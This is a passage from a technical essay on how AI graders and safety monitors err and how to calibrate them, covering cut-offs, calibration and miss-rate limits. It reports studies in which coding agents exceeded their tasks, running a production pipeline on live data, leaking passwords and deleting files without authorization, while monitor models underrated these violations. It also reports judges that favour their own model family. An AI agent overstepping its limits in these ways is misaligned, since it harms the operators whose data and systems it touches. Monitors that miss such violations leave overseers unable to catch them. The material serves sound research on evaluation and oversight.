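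Language models usually rate one case at a time without seeing how common each level is across the cases, so any expectation about that must come from their training or the prompt. The tester can ask for a probability for each level alongside the rating. If truly critical cases get clearly higher probabilities of "critical" than other cases do, yet the grader rarely rates any case critical, the reporting rule is the likely cause. In that case, changing the share of critical cases stated in the prompt should also change the ratings.

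The missing level 1 ratings in EQUITRIAGE may be partly due to models expecting level 1 to be rare. Only 5.9% of the hospital's patients were level 1 before Young and Matthews balanced the sample, so a model that expected the usual mix of patients would use level 1 too seldom. But the step-by-step prompt gave no information about how common level 1 was, and with it Gemini 3 Flash used level 1 far too often. The L6 chains that the judges of AI agents missed were also rare, but three chains are too few to show why the judges missed them.

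### Habits of particular models

Some rating errors are specific to one model or one company's models. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 logs of AI coding agents on a scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Apollo had inserted failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions, into real coding sessions.

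One log shows an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests. It also ran the full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that are hard to reverse. In another, an agent saved a website token to a shared file after noting, correctly, that tokens of this type are public by design. The judges rated them as follows:

| Judge | Production pipeline (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
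|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a rating of 7 or higher triggers an alert, Sonnet 4.6 misses the serious log and GPT-5.5 raises a false alarm over the trivial one. Each model gave both logs the same rating, so no alert threshold could separate them. But two logs are weak evidence of how well a grader discriminates overall. Across the whole set, GPT-5.5 ordered the logs nearly as well as any judge, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the reference.

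The judges' written explanations help locate the fault. Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the agent had exceeded its task, but discounted the violation because the fix was correct and the system was internal. According to Apollo Research, Claude models often do this when the work looks local or is still only a plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly missed the violations. GPT-5.4 Nano rated too severely because it based its ratings on hypothetical worst cases, and it gave the public token an 8. If an explanation mentions the danger but the rating is still too mild, the boundary or the rubric needs attention. If it never mentions the danger, the grader probably didn't recognize it. These are only clues, because an explanation may not reflect what produced the rating.

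Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes on the same logs. After removing the reference score, Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

These correlations limit what averaging can do. Suppose each judge has a fixed bias plus an error that varies from log to log with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the varying errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average of $J$ judges keeps the average of their biases, and its varying error has standard deviation

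$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}}$$

Averaging the scores of two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 shrinks the varying error by only 6%, compared with 29% if the errors were uncorrelated. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both judges share, but opposite biases can cancel.

Apollo Research found that asking the same model again barely reduced the absolute error for most models. Averaging different models consistently worked better, but the gains were modest. Opus 4.8 alone was off by about 0.88 levels on average, Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 by 0.85, and the best group of three by 0.82. These gains are upper limits, because Apollo Research chose the best groups on the same data it used to score them. Averaging also makes the top of the scale harder to reach, because three judges average 10 only if all of them give a 10.

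The same comparison can help a tester find the cause of an error. If a second run of the model fixes the error, the cause was noise. If only a different company's model fixes it, the cause is probably a tendency of the first model's family. If every model makes the error, the tester should check the prompt, the case and the reference label. In this study the reference labels also came from AI models. These models were told which failure Apollo Research had inserted, and staff agreed with 99 of the 100 labels they checked by hand, but a bias shared by the labelling models and the judges would not show up.

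Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, compared three judges on 3,000 chatbot replies in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The judges worked from identical instructions, so differences between them come from the models. They flagged very different shares of the relevant replies as failures:

| Failure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
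| Poor handling of a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Poor boundaries, such as encouraging dependence | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the mildest judge here, but Apollo Research lists it among the more severe judges of coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of these replies on average, yet it rated the production-pipeline log six levels too mild. In the psychiatric triage study, both models over-rated, by 0.52 and 0.44 levels. Whether a model is lenient or strict therefore depends on the task, so a direction of error measured on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold on another.

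The direction of a grader's error can change between two questions about the same conversation. When asked whether a crisis was present, all three judges flagged more replies than the psychologist whose ratings served as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 9.8%, against the psychologist's 6.9%. But when it rated how well the chatbot had handled a crisis, its scores were on average 1.89 points more favorable than the psychologist's on a five-point scale, though that average covers only about 11 replies.

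Models from the same three companies had also written the replies, so Keeman and Keeman could check whether judges favour their own family. Gemini scored Google's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while the GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family's replies 0.12 lower. Keeman and Keeman conclude that only Gemini plays favourites. But Gemini scored everyone's replies generously, and Claude scored everyone's harshly. The published averages imply these gaps between each judge and the mean of the other two:

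| Judge | Gap on other companies' replies | Gap on its own company's replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.56 | +0.99 | +0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.89 | −0.12 | +0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

Claude was more lenient towards its own family than Gemini was towards its own, relative to each judge's usual severity. Such leniency need not be favouritism. The GPT and Claude judges gave Google's replies an average of 3.16, against 3.86 for all replies, and judges may disagree more about weak replies than about good ones. Settling this would require human ratings of enough replies from each company, but Keeman and Keeman had only one psychologist, who scored 201 replies.

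### Errors confined to one kind of case

A grader may also place its boundaries well for most cases but misjudge one kind. In 20 of the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies, the chatbots recorded serious ongoing harm, such as severe deterioration or a person no longer able to stay safe, but still chose "within 24 to 48 hours". They often gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as the reason. Seven of the misses came from a single case of severe panic with complete collapse. In two others, the chatbot recommended immediate hospital admission but chose the milder level. Lowering every boundary might catch some of these emergencies, but it would also increase over-rating among cases the chatbots already rate too high.

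Pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant detail can expose such errors without any reference label. Young and Matthews changed only the patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of 9,346 pairs, and it rated the woman less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. If each change is one level, women's ratings average only about 0.04 of a level less urgent than men's, so this bias would barely affect the average signed error.

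The same method works for features of the text. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered all four models' relevance ratings. A safety tester could shorten incident reports in the same way to check whether length alone raises a grader's severity ratings.

### Cautious safety training

A grader may over-rate because developers train chatbots to be careful with dangerous subjects, but this is unconfirmed. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that such training could explain their own results, as could training text full of stories about people's mental health getting worse.

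The indirect evidence comes from refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training. Base models, trained only to predict text, almost never refused anything. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and in these models it also produced most of the safety behaviour. After this stage, the models reliably refused harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Refusing is different from rating, though, and instruction tuning changes much more than a model's caution.

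Two experiments bear on a narrower version of the idea, that medical wording in the prompt triggers the caution. Zhang and colleagues removed all clinical terms from the clock-drawing prompt. If those terms had made GPT-5 avoid extreme scores, its accuracy at the ends of the scale should have improved. Instead, accuracy fell from 22% to 5% on the fives and barely changed on the zeros. In the psychiatric study, a prompt that neither mentioned triage nor defined the levels reduced over-rating only from 46% to 40%. The users' messages still described psychiatric problems, though, so caution triggered by the subject itself could have remained after both changes.

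Training can also be used to explain errors in the opposite direction. Keeman and Keeman attribute their judges' mildness to training that rewards warmth and agreeableness, but they did not test this interpretation either. If training can explain errors in both directions, appealing to it doesn't predict which way a grader will err. Over-rating also occurs on tasks that give graders no reason for caution, such as judging search results.

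A direct test would give one model the same cases before and after its safety training and estimate its boundaries and discrimination each time. If caution is the cause, the boundaries should drop while the order of the cases stays much the same. None of these studies made that comparison.

### From pattern to likely cause

A grader may fit several rows of this table at once, as the essay judges did.

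| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The direction changes with new labels or another answer format | Reference labels or format | Re-label a sample and repeat the test in the format users see |
| Errors run one way along the scale, and the order is sound | Misplaced boundaries | Fit a relabelling on some answers and see whether it improves others |
| Mild cases come out too high and severe ones too low, by more than noise explains | Range compression | Try another prompt and add scored examples |
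| Cases from two neighbouring levels get the higher rating equally often | Poor discrimination between those levels | See whether probabilities or a clearer rubric separate them |
| The grader under-rates a rare level but gives its cases higher probabilities | Reporting the most probable level | Change the share of such cases stated in the prompt |
| A repeat run makes the same error, and another company's model does not | Habit of a model or its family | Compare errors case by case across companies |
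| Errors gather in one kind of case, or follow an irrelevant detail | Misreading of that feature | Test pairs that differ only in that feature |
| Boundaries drop after safety training, and the order stays the same | Cautious training (a conjecture so far) | Compare the model before and after the training |

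## Choosing a cut-off from unequal costs

Even a grader with no correctable faults will be unsure about some cases. Someone then has to decide how likely a serious level must be before a person or system acts, and this cut-off follows from the costs of over-rating and under-rating.

Suppose a grader puts the probability that a case is serious at $p$, and the operator can either escalate the case or leave it. Escalating a mild case costs $C_{\text{over}}$, so the expected cost of escalating is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{over}}$. Leaving a serious case costs $C_{\text{under}}$, so the expected cost of leaving it is $p\,C_{\text{under}}$. Escalating is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

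$$p > \frac{C_{\text{over}}}{C_{\text{over}} + C_{\text{under}}} = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes this rule from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off is 50%. At a cost ratio of 20, it is 1/21, about 4.8%. In the chat service's cost table, the ratio was 20 for sending a request to review and 0.2 for suspending an account. The service should review a request once there is a 4.8% chance that it needs review, but suspend the account only when it is 83% sure that the request is high rather than medium.

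A low cut-off produces many false alarms by design. Of the cases that sit exactly at 4.8%, 20 in 21 are mild.

Both costs are measured relative to the cost of the right action. If a miss does 20 units of harm but saves a review that would have cost 1 unit, its net cost is 19 units and the cut-off is 5%.

The rule also changes the boundary for rare levels. In the earlier example with 100 critical cases among 10,000, the evidence had to be 99 times as likely in a critical case as in a non-critical one before "critical" became the more probable answer. At a cost ratio of 20, it has to be only about 5 times as likely (99/20), and the best boundary on the grader's reading falls from 3.03 to 2.03.

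| Boundary | How the operator chose it | Critical cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fewest errors on a half-critical test set | 7 | 661 | 801 |
| 2.03 | Cost rule | 17 | 208 | 548 |
| 3.03 | Fewest errors on real traffic | 51 | 12 | 1,032 |

Most graders come with a 50% cut-off, because they report whichever answer they assign the higher probability. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open-weight chat models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Suppose the same error rates held for 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and that a missed harmful message costs 20 units and a false alarm costs 1. Flagging nothing would cost 2,000 units. The most accurate of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, would cost about 2,015, and the other five would cost more. GPT-4.1 mini, tested for comparison, would cost about 1,060. Some of the harmless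 items come from a benchmark designed to provoke false alarms, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. Still, a moderator that performs well on a balanced benchmark can be worse than no moderator until someone adjusts its cut-off.

### Ratings on a scale of several levels

With more than two levels, the simplest assumption is that cost grows in proportion to distance: each level of under-rating costs $u$ and each level of over-rating costs $o$. Start at the bottom of the scale and consider moving the rating up from level $k$ to $k+1$. If the case belongs at $k$ or below, the move costs an extra $o$. If it belongs above $k$, the move saves $u$. With $T$ as the level the case deserves, moving up is worthwhile as long as $u\,P(T>k) > o\,P(T\le k)$, which rearranges to

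$$P(T \le k) < \frac{u}{u+o}$$

The best rating is therefore the first level at which the cumulative probability reaches $u/(u+o)$. Statisticians call this level a quantile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the result to Koenker and Bassett in 1978.

Suppose a grader gives levels 1 to 4 the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The cumulative probabilities are 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 and 1. With $o = 1$, each rating has the following expected cost:

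| Cost ratio $u/o$ | Quantile needed | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 3 | Rate 4 | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.10 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 6.30 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 14.00 | 5.55 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 4 |

Level 1 is the most probable level, but it has the lowest expected cost only if the cost ratio is below about 1.2. Level 2 has the lowest expected cost from there to 4, level 3 from 4 to 19, and level 4 above 19. At a ratio of 20, the expected cost of level 4 is only 0.05 lower than that of level 3, so anyone unsure whether the ratio is 15 or 25 can choose either level without adding much to the expected cost.

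The usual ways of reducing a set of probabilities to one number also assume particular costs. As *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains, the most probable value is best if all errors cost the same regardless of size, the median if cost grows in proportion to the error, equally in both directions, and the mean if it grows with the square of the error. In this example, the most probable level and the median are both 1, while the mean is 1.7, which rounds to 2. A grader that reports its most probable level is therefore treating all errors as equally costly, even if nobody chose that rule.

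Real costs seldom grow in a straight line. The general rule in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) works for any cost table. If $C(a,k)$ is the cost of giving rating $a$ to a case that belongs at level $k$, choose the rating with the smallest

$$\sum_k p_k\, C(a,k)$$

Here is the chat service's table with the same four probabilities. To fill in the entries missing from the earlier example, we assume that any needless review costs 1 and any wrongful suspension costs 30.

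| Rating and action | Safe (55%) | Low (25%) | Medium (15%) | High (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: answer | 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 48 | 5.4 |
| Low: answer with a warning | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 48 | 5.5 |
| Medium: hold for review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.1 |
| High: refuse and suspend | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 28.5 |

Holding the request for review has by far the lowest expected cost. If the service had applied the quantile rule to the whole scale with the ratio of 20 from its review boundary, it would have suspended the account, which has an expected cost 26 times as high.

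The costs can also differ from case to case. An AI agent that deletes files does more harm on a live server than on a disposable copy, so the same probability of deletion can justify an alert on the server but not on the copy.

### Getting probabilities from a grader

These rules need a probability for each level, but graders usually return only the level. The probabilities can come from the grader's token probabilities, which a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of one) before choosing one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens. The same method works for the tokens "1" to "4".

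This method has two weaknesses. First, some companies' interfaces give probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, and others give none. Second, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), graders that write out their reasoning before scoring often end up with most of the probability on a single score. In the four-level example, the choice of level 4 depended entirely on the last 5% of the probability. If that 5% disappears while the grader reasons, the cost rule will choose a lower level.

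Another method is to ask the grader many times and count its answers. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) then chooses the score that minimizes a given loss over the sampled answers. However, estimating small probabilities takes many samples. A level with a 5% probability will be missing from 20 samples 36% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 59 samples. Repetition also doesn't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time.

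A third method is to fit a small statistical model to labelled cases. The simplest version is a count. If 12% of the cases that a grader calls medium turn out to be critical, a medium rating means a 12% chance of critical. A logistic regression can do the same with token probabilities or several graders' ratings as inputs. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a filter to predict how likely a half-written answer is to turn unsafe, using many sampled continuations. The filter's average calibration error was 72% lower than that of the best existing method.

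Hu compared the methods that need no fitting. Token probabilities were best at picking out likely errors for all six models, ahead of agreement among five repeated answers. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was closer to their actual accuracy, but ten steps are too few to separate a 2% risk from a 5% one.

### When the probabilities are wrong

If a grader is calibrated, 5% of the cases to which it assigns a 5% probability of being serious are serious. All six of Hu's models were overconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 0 and 1. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds by a number fitted on labelled cases. The best-fitting number ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

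Temperature scaling leaves 50% at 50% and keeps cases in the same order, so it does not change the models' verdicts at the ordinary 50% cut-off, but it can change many of them at a cut-off of 4.8%. A 1% probability of harm becomes 15% after scaling for OLMo and 37% for Llama, which moves both from below the 4.8% cut-off to above it.

Those figures apply to Hu's test set, where half the items are harmful. If only 1% of real messages are harmful, an operator has to divide the odds by 99, which lowers the two probabilities to about 0.2% and 0.6%. An operator who made only the first correction would flag both messages, while one who made both would flag neither. The second correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in real use as in the test set, and that only their proportions differ.

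Overconfidence can remove all the benefit of a cost-based cut-off. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an osteoarthritis screening example in which a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the cut-off is one third. With correct probabilities, this cut-off lowers the expected cost by 17.4%. That reduction disappears when an overconfident model gives a probability of 0.229, below the cut-off, when the true one is 0.40.

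An operator who doubts the probabilities can skip the formula, try every cut-off on labelled cases, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires a score that ranks cases in roughly the right order. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score tuned for one cut-off may be unreliable at others. A calibrated score, by contrast, lets the operator work out a new cut-off whenever the costs or the mix of cases change.

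*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested both approaches on IT help-desk tickets. Routing a ticket wrongly had a cost of 5, and passing it to a person had a cost of 1. Cut-offs chosen on labelled data reduced the cost for all four trained classifiers. In seven setups that used prompted language models, the fixed formula sent every ticket to a person. This avoided wrong routings but automated nothing, because the models' confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

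### Putting the costs into training

A developer can shift a grader's errors by making under-ratings count for more during training. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) found that an asymmetric loss made a disease-severity model's under-ratings rarer and smaller than a symmetric loss did, without hurting overall accuracy. *CRS-Triage* (2026) repeatedly raised the penalty on under-triage in an emergency-department model, and each time under-triage fell and over-triage rose. The paper recommends a penalty ratio of 3 as a practical compromise, but a ratio chosen for the good scores it produces reflects the model's abilities more than the harm to patients.

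Training a model with unequal costs can work less well than training it normally and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and everyday images in *Misaligned by Design*. In the main experiment, they trained one set of networks with pneumonia weighted 99 times as heavily as any other condition. They trained another set without weights and applied the 99-to-1 weighting to its predictions afterwards. They scored both sets by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the first, but the second had a lower average loss (0.749 against 0.805). Adjusting afterwards did better in all seven comparisons, with gains from 1.4% to 27.3%.

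Their explanation is that weighting distorts what a network learns. If the true probability of the weighted condition is $q$ and its weight is $w$, a two-class network trained to minimize the weighted loss should report

$$p_w = \frac{wq}{wq + (1-q)}$$

With a weight of 99, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. Learning to tell these two patients apart would barely change the network's predictions, so training does little to encourage it.

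This argument is weaker near the cut-off. At a cost ratio of 99, the cut-off is a 1% risk, and weighted predictions are very sensitive around it. A true risk of 0.1% becomes a prediction of 9%, and a true risk of 1% becomes 50%. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting could help on tasks where the first stages of learning are easy. Their experimental result is therefore the better case for adjusting afterwards, though the improvement is smaller for final decisions than for probabilities. The networks' classifications scored 5.8% better for pneumonia, but no better for two of the other three lung and heart conditions. The experiments used image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language-model graders.

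Research on rare classes supports the same conclusion. Many developers repeat or invent examples of the rare class during training, which has much the same effect as weighting it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method of this kind, describes a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which resampling made models strongly overestimate the rare class. Moving the cut-off improved the balance between misses and false alarms just as much as resampling did. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), models with class weights had calibration errors of 0.23 to 0.29, while two models refitted without weights had errors of 0.002 and 0.003.

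*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) gives a way to recover the original probabilities from a weighted model. Without that step, an operator can easily count the same cost twice. Suppose a developer trains a grader with a weight of 20 on serious cases, and an operator who doesn't know this applies the 4.8% cut-off. The grader outputs 4.8% when the true probability is only 0.25%, so the operator is acting as if a miss were 400 times as bad as a false alarm.

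Most people who use an AI grader can't retrain it, so in practice they choose between moving the cut-off according to cost and setting a limit on misses.

### Limiting the miss rate instead

Some operators can't say how many false alarms a miss is worth, but they can set a limit on misses, such as 5% of critical cases. They can use Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps one kind of error (here, misses) below a limit and makes the other (false alarms) as rare as possible.

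*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that lowering the cut-off until the grader misses exactly 5% of the labelled critical cases may still leave the true miss rate above the 5% limit, because those cases are only a sample. With 200 critical cases, this method allows 10 misses, and there is a 58% chance that the true rate is above 5%. The Neyman-Pearson method sorts the critical cases by score and places the cut-off low enough to keep this chance small, say at most 5%. It allows only four misses with 200 cases and none with 59, the minimum from the earlier table of sample sizes.

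Conformal risk control sets a looser condition. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) acts as if one extra case had the worst possible outcome. For misses, that means choosing a cut-off at which

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $m$ is the number of misses among $n$ labelled critical cases and $\alpha$ is the limit. With a limit of 5%, 19 cases are enough to use the method, and 200 cases allow nine misses.

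| Method, with 200 critical cases and a 5% limit | Misses allowed | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the observed miss rate to the limit | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 45% |
| Neyman-Pearson with 95% confidence | 4 | 3% |

The high figure in the second row is consistent with the theorem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. A company that calibrates hundreds of graders can rely on that average, but a hospital that calibrates one grader once has more reason to prefer the third row.

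Both methods need the labelled cases and the future ones to come from the same source. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may not hold in practice, and it fails when attackers change their methods to get past the grader. Conformal risk control also needs a loss that never rises as the cut-off is lowered. The miss rate meets this condition, but the total cost of misses and false alarms does not, because lowering the cut-off reduces the cost of misses and increases the cost of false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker guarantee is still possible if the labelled sample is large compared with the number of cut-offs being considered.

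On an ordinal scale, each level can have its own limit on under-rating. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) limits the chance that a patient at each level gets a milder rating, starting with the most severe level, and then minimizes the remaining errors. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) lets the user set both the limit and the accepted chance of exceeding it for each level. A four-level scale might have limits of 5% for critical cases, 10% for high and 20% for medium. At 95% confidence, these limits would require at least 59 labelled critical cases, 29 high and 14 medium.

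The wording of a limit matters because similar-sounding rates have different denominators. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the false omission rate, the share of messages let through that are in fact harmful. If 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that lets everything through has a false omission rate of 1%, so it would meet a 1% limit while missing every harmful message. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the share of wrong verdicts among the cases an AI judge decides, and leaves the rest for people. That limit counts errors in both directions equally, so it does not control the miss rate.

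A limit on misses still implies a cost ratio. In the example with 100 critical cases among 10,000, a 5% miss rate requires a boundary of about 1.36 and produces about 870 false alarms. Compared with the cost rule's boundary of 2.03, this catches 12 more critical cases and raises about 660 more false alarms, an average of 55 for each extra case. Catching the last of those cases adds about 150 false alarms. A looser limit would suit an operator who would not accept that many to catch one more critical case.

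### Caution in the rating or in the cut-off

An operator who wants to be careful could also instruct the grader to give a higher rating whenever a case is unclear. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did something similar in the 1980s when it estimated cancer risks from chemicals, aiming for a "plausible upper bound" rather than the most accurate figure. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, argued that this mixed up two jobs: assessors should estimate the risk as accurately as they can, and policymakers should then decide how much weight to put on avoiding it.

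Their first objection is that cautious adjustments multiply. If an estimate is the product of five factors and the assessor doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. The same can happen when AI systems pass cases along a chain. Suppose a case has a 2% chance of being critical. One model summarizes it, a second rates it and a third decides whether to raise an alert, and each triples the estimated risk as a precaution. The estimate rises from 2% to 6%, then 18%, then 54%. At a cost ratio of 20, the cut-off is 4.8%, so the right decision is to leave the case alone, but the first tripling puts the estimate above the cut-off. After the third, the case would trigger an alert even if misses and false alarms cost the same.

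Tripling the risk estimate three times lowers the effective cut-off from 4.8% to 0.18%, which would be right only if a miss were about 570 times as bad as a false alarm. It also raises the estimate to 100% for any case with a true risk above 3.7%, so a reviewer can no longer tell a 4% case from a 90% one.

Uneven caution can also put risks in the wrong order. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the estimates may replace the safer substance with the more dangerous one. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that policymakers who know the figures are inflated start to discount them, and may discount the wrong ones.

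In the main reply, *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Finkel (1989) argued that no single figure is free of value judgments. Reporting the 95th percentile of an uncertain risk treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, while reporting the median treats them as equally bad. This uses the quantile rule in reverse, working from the percentile to the ratio, since 19/(19+1) is 0.95. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the philosophical version of this claim, that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can settle. A grader that must return one level also has to make such a trade-off.

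Finkel also thought that critics exaggerated how fast caution builds up. Multiplying three 95th percentiles together gives the 99.8th percentile of the combined risk, if the three uncertainties are independent and follow the same bell-shaped pattern on a logarithmic scale. The critics' shortcut would put it above the 99.98th. But even his corrected figure supports their case, because the 99.8th percentile corresponds to a cost ratio of about 500. Three assessors who each think an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate will jointly produce an estimate more cautious than any of them would choose.

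The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Both reject basing decisions on the most likely value of a risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a chemical whose risk is 1 in 100,000 with 90% probability and 1 in 10,000 with 10% probability. They recommend using the average, about 2 in 100,000, which is almost twice the most likely figure. Finkel concedes that uneven caution can send money to the smaller of two risks.

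The best argument for putting some caution in the estimate is practical. A manager who receives only a best estimate can't add a sensible safety margin, because the right margin depends on how bad the risk could plausibly be. A fixed multiplier would be too cautious for some risks and not cautious enough for others. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report, considers a traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take no time or 20 minutes. An adviser who says "10 minutes" hides that range, which is what the traveller needs to know.

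An AI grader can solve this by passing on the probability of each level along with the rating. A later system or reviewer can then apply the cost ratio once, when deciding what to do. The National Academies appendix also argues that a first screening must be cautious, which is consistent with this approach. Nobody checks the cases that the first filter drops, so it has a high cost ratio and needs a low cut-off, but it can still pass an uninflated probability to the next stage.

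The solution doesn't work when people see only the rating. Someone who asks a health app how soon to see a doctor gets one answer and acts on it. Nobody applies a cut-off later, and few users could turn "5% chance of an emergency" into a decision, so the rating itself should take the costs into account. In the four-level example, an app with a cost ratio of 9 should recommend level 3, even though level 1 is the most probable. It should describe this as a precaution, because a user who reads it as a statement of how ill they probably are will be needlessly frightened.

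Even then, more caution is not always safer, because people may start ignoring warnings. In the bell-curve example, lowering the boundary from 2.03 to 1.5 raises the number of critical cases caught from 83 to 93 but more than triples the false alarms. If the extra false alarms lead users to ignore 11% of all warnings, they cancel out the gain.

Deliberate caution also complicates later audits. At a cost ratio of 20, the four-level example gets a rating of 4, although its expected true level is 1.7. Across many such cases, the mean signed error would be +2.3 levels even if the grader had followed its instructions. An auditor who saw only the ratings might lower them and remove the protection, so the operator should store the original probabilities and the cost ratio with each rating.

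## Correcting a grader and watching for change

Moving a cut-off changes what happens after a rating but leaves the rating wrong. Anyone who publishes the ratings, or passes them to a system with different cut-offs, also has to correct the grader. The remedies, from cheapest to most expensive, are to rewrite the level descriptions, relabel the output using cases of known severity, model the grader's severity, and add graders.

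### Rewriting the level descriptions

Rewording the description helps when the grader lacks a rule that the human raters had. If reviewers count a threat as high only when it names a target, the description should include that rule, with one example just above the boundary and one just below. Scored examples helped GPT-5 in this way when it graded the best clock drawings, but did little for the worst.

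Rewording the instructions helps less when the grader notices the evidence but weighs it wrongly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge of code quality that gave 4 out of 5 to a library containing live passwords. The library also silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as defensive programming. Wahi spent four rounds tightening the definitions, capping scores for known defects and adding checking steps. The judge initially matched 25 of 54 reference scores, and it matched between 23 and 25 after these rounds. A fifth change, asking for the reasons before the score instead of after it, raised the matches to 28. Three extra matches are weak evidence for the new order, though the mean absolute error also fell, from 0.67 to 0.57 points.

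Repeated rewriting can also overfit the prompt to the cases used for tuning it. Wahi's judge matched 80% of the scores in the 15 tuning cases but 51.9% overall, which implies about 41% on the other 39. A model supplied the reference scores for those 39, so some of the gap may come from the reference scores themselves.

More elaborate prompts have not done better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on four sets of expert-scored answers, including a set of 596 responses to harmful requests. A single plain rubric was the most accurate overall, ahead of rubrics rewritten by a model, rubrics split into weighted sub-criteria and automatically optimized prompts. The paper's headline gain of 9 to 25 percentage points does not measure what the rubric adds, because the baseline models used the same rubric.

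Any rewording can shift the grader's severity. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of AI essay graders, paraphrased its rubrics. The graders' order from harshest to mildest hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). The operator therefore has to measure the signed error again after each rewording.

### Relabelling from anchor cases

An anchor case is one whose level people have already agreed on. The operator runs the grader on a set of anchors, calculates its average signed error and subtracts that from later ratings. On a short scale, the operator can instead correct ratings with a conversion table like the one that raised the psychiatric chatbots' accuracy.

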